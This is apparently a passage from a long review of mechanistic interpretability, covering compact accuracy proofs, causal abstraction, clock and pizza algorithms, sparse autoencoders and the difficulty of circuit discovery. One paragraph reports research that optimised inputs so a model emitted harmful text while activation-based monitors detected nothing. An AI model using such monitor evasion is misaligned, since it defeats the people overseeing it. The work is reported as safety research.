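Size may not be the only obstacle to understanding a network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes small transformers trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested on inputs of 51 to 150. Researchers could turn most of the networks that handled the longer inputs into short programs, but they usually failed with the others, which were of similar size. A network that has learned a general method may be more likely to have a short explanation than one that relies on a patchwork of partial methods.

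### Shorter proofs

Another way to measure understanding of a network is to try to prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, relative to the other numbers. For the input 10, 12, 11 and 9, the head therefore puts about 71% of its attention on the 12 and 21% on the 11.

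Gross and colleagues then proved a minimum accuracy for each network, using different amounts of this knowledge in different proofs. The minimum accuracies from three of these proofs, averaged over the 151 networks, are as follows.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the routes through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
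| Use more details of how the head works | 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking every input requires no understanding of the network. For the second proof, the researchers split the network into the part that directs attention, the part that copies, and the direct route that bypasses the attention head. They could then check only inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst-case order. This made the proof about four million times shorter.

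A better understanding of a network should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee about its accuracy, or a better guarantee from a proof of the same length. Length alone doesn't measure understanding, because a one-line proof can show that any network is right at least 0% of the time. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. They also found some evidence that the guarantee weakens less when the account of the mechanism is more faithful to the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to networks that do clock arithmetic.

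The guarantee fell to 70% mainly because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a network contains 100 small unexplained effects, each of which could shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 1. But a proof must allow for all of them shifting the score the same way, for a total of 10. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build such proofs from features found by a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They would again have to bound the errors that arise when several features act on the same neuron.

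ARC supported the work on compact proofs but thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that unexplained effects are unrelated until somebody finds a pattern in them. Interpretability researchers already reason this way when they assume that no other neuron cancels out the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied. Nobody has proved this, but it is a reasonable assumption until someone finds such a neuron. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this approach to a network that picks the largest number. According to ARC, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, but unlike guarantees from a valid proof, they could be wrong.

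### Success with random networks

ARC's clearest success since AlgZoo has been with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights and estimates each network's average output over random inputs.

The basic step is simple for a single unit. Suppose its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum then also follows the standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running any inputs. In later layers, the distributions aren't exactly bell curves, so the researchers track averages, how pairs of activations vary together, and corrections that involve three or more activations at once.

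With 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the methods started to do worse than sampling when the researchers tracked the most detailed corrections. The methods also work well for rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs, one version estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling that many inputs would usually not turn up such an event.

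These results are good evidence that estimates that use no inputs can beat sampling, but they are less informative about explaining trained networks. The method works because random weights have no special structure, whereas a trained network performs well because of its structure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as partly structured and partly random, and expect to need the training history to identify the structure. ARC's overview says the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk given at the end of August 2026, still described networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

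Cryptography gives another reason to want a network's training history. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. A network's weights, scrambled this way, would still be a complete low-level description of it, but studying them would be hopeless. Ordinary training, though, isn't designed to scramble weights.

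Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, is more optimistic in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always been able to explain surprising results eventually. But he puts the odds that explaining a trained network is not much harder than training it at less than even.

### An estimate that nobody follows

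An estimate can meet ARC's standard without helping anyone to understand the network. A layer of 256 units has 256³, or about 16.8 million, ordered triples of activations, and a researcher who tracked how the activations in every triple vary together would have far too many numbers to read. The final estimate might be excellent, but the calculation wouldn't be intelligible to her in de Regt's sense. ARC accepts this, and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". It mainly wants to predict rare, dangerous behaviour, and an accurate estimate is useful for that even if nobody can follow the calculation.

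People can also understand a good deal about a network without an estimate. Someone who knows that Gross and colleagues' networks attend to larger numbers and copy them can see that 12 and 11 are harder to separate than 12 and 3. If she also knows that copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, she can expect trouble when all four inputs are that small. Neither prediction requires a proof. Much of the shortfall in a guarantee of 70% comes from assuming the worst about small errors, so the figure doesn't mean that she understands only 70% of the network.

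ARC's test with noisy weights measures part of what Woodward means by explanation, because a good method has to predict correctly what would happen under many different changes to the weights. But average accuracy doesn't show which inputs the network gets wrong. Two networks could each be right 95.3% of the time, one failing mostly on nearly equal numbers and the other when the second-largest number comes early in the list. Correct estimates of their accuracy wouldn't distinguish them, although the reasoning behind the estimates might.

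The numerical standard is most useful as a check on overconfidence. The account of five units in the 432-parameter network is clear and probably right about those units, but a reader couldn't calculate the network's accuracy from it, even though she could easily think she knows how the network works. Keane's result suggests another test that people could try without that calculation. If the other eight numbers in a list cause the mistakes, someone who understands how they do so should be able to look at two lists with the same two largest numbers in the same places and say which one the network will get wrong.

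## Whether a network has one correct mechanistic description

Two explanations of a network could contradict each other about how it works even if a reader could predict its mistakes from either one. Craver holds that an explanation should describe how a system actually produces a phenomenon, which implies that at least one of the two is wrong or incomplete. Research on crabs and lobsters suggests that the question is more complicated.

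In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons controls the muscles of the pylorus, a part of the stomach that filters food. The neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with three model cells, testing more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About a fifth produced a rhythm in the right order, and roughly 450,000 also matched recordings from real animals in details such as the length of each burst. Some of these circuits behaved almost identically even though their synapses and ion channels differed greatly. In 2006, David Schulz and colleagues found that real crabs vary too, with some ion-channel properties of the same identified neuron differing two- to fourfold between animals.

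This is an example of multiple realisability, the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour or carry out the same computation. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that an octopus could feel pain without a brain like a human's.

Mechanists can accept this kind of multiple realisability, because each simulated circuit has definite parts with definite strengths and therefore a correct description, even though the descriptions differ. But researchers have to be careful about generalising across circuits. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging the properties of several model neurons with the same behaviour can produce a neuron that behaves differently from all of them. The differences between circuits also affect predictions about what would happen if conditions changed. When Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the circuits of several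 crabs, the rhythm sped up similarly in all of them, but at high temperatures it broke down differently in different animals.

A harder problem arises when two incompatible descriptions fit the same network with fixed weights. A network can also contain two routes to the same answer, as self-repair shows, but one correct description can include both routes. To find out whether incompatible descriptions ever fit the same network, researchers need to define what makes a description fit.

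### Matching an algorithm to a network

The most developed definition is causal abstraction, a formal relation in which a simple algorithm and a network respond in matching ways to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it means for any system to carry out a computation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm fits if

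τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover. In other words, someone can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and she will end up with the same values.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the units that match no variable.

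Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation holds in both. Two matching pairs count as "yes", and so do two mismatched pairs. If each object is a 0 or a 1, a simple algorithm is:

The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂ and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄ and to 0 otherwise, and outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

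A simplified version of their network has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. Under the proposed map, h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, which is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. The units h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂ in the same way.

An interchange intervention tests this map by using activation patching to check a prediction. The researcher patches activations from one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. She then makes the matching change to the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

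In one example, the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0. On the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". On the source, the first pair doesn't match, so B₁ = 0. If the researcher puts that value into the algorithm's run on the base, both variables are 0 and the answer changes to "yes". In the network, the hidden activations on the base are 0, 0, 0, 1. Replacing the first two with their source values gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and since 1 + 0 = 0 + 1, the network also outputs "yes".

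Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two answers agree:

accuracy = matching answers / base–source pairs tested.

Here there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and the accuracy is 100% for both variables. If the researcher wrongly supposes that h₁ and h₂ store the first object, x₁, the accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, because the network's answer agrees with the prediction only when the base and source have the same second object.

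In trained networks, the variables rarely correspond to neurons so neatly. Geiger and others trained a network on a version of this task and found no groups of neurons that matched the variables. They did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them by new directions instead of by neurons. For example, a researcher could describe two neurons by the sum and difference of their activations. On the base, the activations are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. On the source, both are 5, so the sum is 10. Replacing the base's sum with the source's and keeping the difference at 2 gives the neurons new activations of 6 and 4. An alignment map is a function that converts activations into new coordinates, and distributed alignment search trains one to maximize the accuracy.

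### How many descriptions fit one network

A network with two hidden units shows how two descriptions can fit and how an intervention can separate them. The task is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The units are

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

and the network outputs h₁ − 2h₂, which counts as true if it is above 0.5.

On one reading of the XOR network, h₁ is an OR gate, true when it is above zero, h₂ is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND". On another, h₁ already encodes the answer, because it equals 1 exactly when XOR is true, and the output just reports whether h₁ is 1. Both readings give the right answer for all four inputs. But suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces h₁ with 2, its value on (1, 1). The first reading predicts true, because OR is true and AND is false, while the second predicts false, because h₁ isn't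 1. The network outputs 2, which counts as true, so the second reading fails.

Interchange interventions don't always leave a single candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, which is small enough to search almost exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that could each perform the task perfectly on its own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 ways of labelling its units as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

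Larger networks had more descriptions, with the typical number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement for an algorithm. The number of descriptions fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but showed no clear further drop beyond four gates. This fits the idea behind Cao and Yamins' contravariance principle that harder demands leave fewer possibilities.

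These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and they count circuits separately even when they differ by a single unimportant connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a description has little behaviour to match. Still, at least two different algorithms passed the strictest test they used. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

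Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may use any invertible alignment map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof also requires some fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Each layer's activations must determine which input the network received, and for each possible output there must be some activations that would produce it. The network must also have enough layers and units to follow the algorithm's steps in order.

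If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from them, then select activations that make the network output that answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the map did the computation.

In experiments, this happened even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John", and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. On the task with two pairs of objects, the variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when the maps were rotations. This difference had seemed informative, but flexible maps made the variables easy to find in every layer.

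### Clocks and pizzas

The clearest cases of different mechanisms for one task come from networks that do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turns each number a into an angle wa and represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network then adds the angles with the help of the identity

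cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for sines. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the right answer, 2, scores cos(360°) = 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores nearly as high, at cos(330°), or about 0.87. The network therefore adds scores from several values of k. With k = 5, the answer 2 again scores 1, while 3 scores about −0.87. The totals are 2 and 0, a much wider gap than with k = 1 alone.

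Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks use a different method. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so later units can read the answer from it. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which weakens the signal. The score for c is roughly proportional to

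|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 7 and 9 + 5 both equal 2. With k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 7 + 7 and cos(60°) = 0.5 for 9 + 5. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about 9 + 5, while a clock network should be equally confident about both. Zhong and colleagues used tests like this to distinguish the two. Changes in the architecture could switch networks from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several such algorithms in parallel.

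Clock and pizza networks, like Prinz's model circuits, have different mechanisms, and a researcher who attributes the clock algorithm to a pizza network makes a false prediction. Their existence doesn't raise a philosophical problem about whether a network has one correct description.

The disagreement over group operations is closer to two descriptions of the same kind of network. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The task is to take two shuffles, a and b, and name the single shuffle c with the same result. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks represent each shuffle by a matrix ρ and multiply the matrices. The score for c is then proportional to the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

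ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹,

which is largest when c is correct. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the clock's cosine.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied similar networks and reported a different algorithm, based on sets of shuffles called cosets. For example, if a moves the first card to position 3, and b moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then c must move the first card to position 5. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one. Stander and colleagues saw their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues as a sign of how hard it is to confirm such claims.

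Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure in these networks that neither account had described, and used it to partly reconcile the two. They tested their account by turning it into proofs of the networks' accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. For 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% with less computation than checking every case. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This suggests that the earlier accounts were incomplete rather than equally correct, though the new account did not yield as strong a guarantee for the other 55% of the networks.

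### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Researchers of large models usually have no candidate algorithm to start from, so many use sparse autoencoders to find the parts first. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is how active the feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few or weakly active features. It doesn't reward finding the parts that the network uses.

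Suppose a network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1). A red square then has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder can describe these with two features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one feature for "red square", in the direction (1, 1)/√2, at a strength of about 1.4. If red squares are common and training penalises total strength, it favours the combined feature, even if the network's later layers use colour and shape separately.

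Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first. It split a feature for Einstein into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders also found features that smaller ones had missed. Leask and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't find a standard set of basic parts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the autoencoder's random seed. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

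The different sets can all be useful, just as a map of a country's counties and a map of its river basins can both be accurate. But a feature's clear meaning doesn't show that the network uses it as a unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. In their view, a sparse autoencoder gives evidence of one sparse description of the activations, and more evidence is needed to call it unique.

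This matters for monitoring models by their activations. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs so that a language model would produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. Against some monitors, these inputs cut detection of harmful outputs from 100% to 0% and still produced harmful text about 90% of the time. A model may therefore be able to produce harmful text without using the direction that corresponds to harmfulness on ordinary inputs.

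### Restricting the maps

If flexible maps make every algorithm fit, an obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues make room for such a limit by defining implementation relative to a chosen class of maps.

A second description of the task with two pairs shows why the choice matters. In this description, the system works out whether the first pair matches (D₁) and what the final answer is (D₂), then copies D₂ to the output. It has no variable for the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂, so the two descriptions contain the same information in different variables. They differ in which changes are simple. Changing B₁ alone in the first description is equivalent to setting D₁ and replacing the rule that produces D₂ in the second. Whether the second system carries out the first algorithm depends on whether such a compound change counts as a single intervention.

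Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions. Two accounts of a network that translate into each other in this way need not conflict. The OR reading and the second reading of h₁ in the XOR network did conflict, because they predicted different results for the same intervention.

Most researchers allow only linear maps such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support to this restriction. One of their models began to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, whereas a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues couldn't say formally why this should favour linear maps. A network may also store information in a nonlinear way. Róbert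 Csordás and colleagues found small networks that remember a sequence by storing each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no one who had shown that a causal variable was nonlinear in a pretrained large language model.

Even rotations can produce a false match, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. It adds a neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. Its activation is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". A separate direction, which controls the verb, has a value of −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Together, the two values are (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3,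 −1) for "the woman".

Now a researcher swaps values along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The new activations are

h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v.

With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, this gives (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "the man are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, but the swap itself has connected two unrelated directions. Real models also have directions that separate inputs without controlling the behaviour in question, even though nobody added neurons for this purpose. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found false features of this kind using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

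A better restriction is to require that a map work on new cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible maps for the name task on names not used in training, and accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the network handles names in general. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps to allow. This test won't catch every error, since a gender neuron would respond to new nouns too. Ablating the neuron would reveal that error, because the model's ordinary choice of verb wouldn't change.

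### Saying which interventions a claim covers

A more modest reply is to stop claiming that a description is the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind, and which other hypotheses their evidence can't exclude. They call the set containing the researcher's hypothesis and these alternatives an equivalence class.

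For example, a researcher who has only watched the XOR network run on ordinary inputs can't tell whether h₁ is an OR gate or holds the answer. If she swaps activations between runs, she can rule out the second reading. She still shouldn't claim to know what would happen if she set h₁ to −5, because she hasn't tested that.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model's refusal of harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, a researcher can say that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not yet that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around it. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so that nobody can tell them apart without a magnet.

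Some disputes become clearer this way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on a direction can work by activating a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation can still help people predict and control the network. They can both be right, because controlling a network is a different aim from describing what happens in an ordinary run. For Craver, though, a how-actually explanation has to describe what happens in an ordinary run, so abandoning that aim means giving up part of what mechanists wanted.

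### What stays the same across descriptions

Many of the competing circuits may describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the input, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were and searched for a circuit three times in each condition, which produced 75 circuits across five models.

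The circuits differed, and those for rare words were systematically larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word runs also worked. Comparing only the circuits' connections could therefore have wrongly suggested that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search method.

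To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the input or recalling a memorised answer, which relied on different components. The same tests distinguished the two rules. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or differences within a single component. The researchers' result depends on keeping only the connections that the search selected. When they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, a common practice, the circuits' accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the pattern.

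Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, and measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The score is 0 if a network is always more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and high, up to 1, if it is no more similar to its own variants.

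They tested this on six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count to find duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 networks, and networks that shared an algorithm scored high against one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, while sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 against counting algorithms. On the task with "Mary" and "John", GPT-2 models resembled one another, as did Pythia models, but the average score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

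If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one with the same algorithm. For the trained language models, though, Sun and Toneva decided which components didn't matter by relying on circuits that other people had found. If several circuits fit, the choice of circuit could affect the score. They also can't explain why two of the Pythia models scored unusually high against GPT-2 models.

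How much two networks have in common also depends on how abstractly someone describes them. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that clock and pizza networks share a more general algorithm, which combines several rough clues about the answer until only one answer fits them all. That may well be the best description for someone who wants to know what training tends to produce on this task, but predicting whether a particular network will be less confident about 9 + 5 than about 7 + 7 still requires finding out whether it is a clock or a pizza.

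## Whether people can follow the mechanisms of large language models

The clock and pizza algorithms each take a few lines to write down, so people can argue about which one a network uses. A large language model has billions of weights and can do thousands of different things. Optimists and sceptics agree that there is a mechanism behind its behaviours, but disagree about whether people can follow it. Optimists think that these behaviours also have accounts short enough for people to follow, once somebody finds them. Sceptics think that most don't, and that large networks are useful because they do things no short account captures.

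### The case against a short account

This doubt is older than language models. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), the physiologist David Robinson noted that engineers use neural networks to control systems too complex for conventional methods, and that examining the hidden units one by one would defeat the purpose. Yet neurophysiologists spend their careers recording single cells. Using simple networks based on the brain's control of eye movements, he suggested that single units become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. He concluded that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile, and that people may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation. His view also gives little support to Marr's followers, since he thought that knowing a system's function helps very little in predicting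 how its neurons will behave.

Most interpretability researchers now agree with Robinson about single units, which is why they look for features spread over many neurons. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think this doesn't go far enough. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph a person can keep in mind takes less than a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same things. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

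The argument is strong against a short account of everything a model does, but weaker against short accounts of how it does particular things. A telephone directory may hold a million numbers that nobody can summarise in a paragraph, but one sentence is enough to explain how to find any of them, because the names are in alphabetical order. If much of a language model's size comes from stored facts, as Lillicrap and Kording's view of image classifiers suggests, the way it looks them up could still be simple.

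Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short account describes what a model usually does, but much of the model's complexity may serve to handle cases where no simple rule works. The model is also most likely to do something dangerous in those cases. Similarly, someone who knew only that a directory was alphabetical would look for a company called "24 Hour Plumbers" in the wrong place if the directory listed it under T for "twenty-four".

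Hendrycks and Hiscott also think mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, like meteorologists, who forecast the weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks has helped develop one such method, representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to control a model.

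### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short account might exist but take far too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this possibility mathematically. One of their problems is to find a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input x. If M is the network and C is the circuit, the task is to find a C with at most u neurons such that

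C(x) = M(x).

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of neurons. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods can skip most of the sets, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. No known method for such a problem stays reasonably fast on every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and for small circuits. Finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be only a little larger than the smallest one is also hard.

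Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Researchers can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input may take too long to be practical. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a model on a researcher's test sentences but not on others.

Some searches are easy, such as finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another, because a researcher only has to record each neuron's activity. This fits the history of the field, in which researchers have collected millions of features but worked out few circuits.

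A less demanding kind of circuit is also easy to find. In a minimal circuit, removing any neuron changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if the researcher knows at least one neuron whose removal changes the output, even if other neurons are unnecessary. To find such a circuit, she can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most 10,000 runs for a network with 10,000 neurons. ACDC prunes connections in much the same way. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such methods often find something useful, and why their circuits include unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

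Researchers can also check for redundancy if only a few components might be involved. To test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination drawn from ten attention heads, they need to try 1,024 combinations, which is easy. The 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit have about 67 million combinations, and each further head doubles the number.

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved a similar result about explaining minds from their physical parts. They argue that the difficulty would remain even if scientists overcame every practical obstacle to studying brains.

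These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how hard the problems are for trained networks. Finding weights that fit a set of examples is also intractable in the worst case, even for some networks with three units, yet training usually finds good weights. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find than in the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also note that researchers could translate some of the problems into a form for which good general-purpose solvers already exist.

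The results also concern finding a circuit, not following it. A hard sudoku can take hours to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. The proofs don't show whether circuits are like this, but if they are, people could understand a circuit once enough computing power had been used to find it.

### The optimists' conjecture

In "The Urgency of Interpretability," Amodei says he thinks the search for mechanisms is worth the effort and hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that this comparison supports their side, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

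Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the assumption behind such hopes more precisely. They distinguish three kinds of concepts that a machine might use: those people already understand, those people could learn with effort and good explanations, and alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

Nobody had a name for induction heads until researchers found them, but students can now learn the concept in a few minutes. This doesn't show that the remaining unfamiliar concepts will be as easy to learn, since researchers tend to understand the easy ones first.

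Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, if that intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". This is the strong form of what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have unlimited time, good explanations, and aids such as notes and software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for either form, and they leave defining the classes to others.

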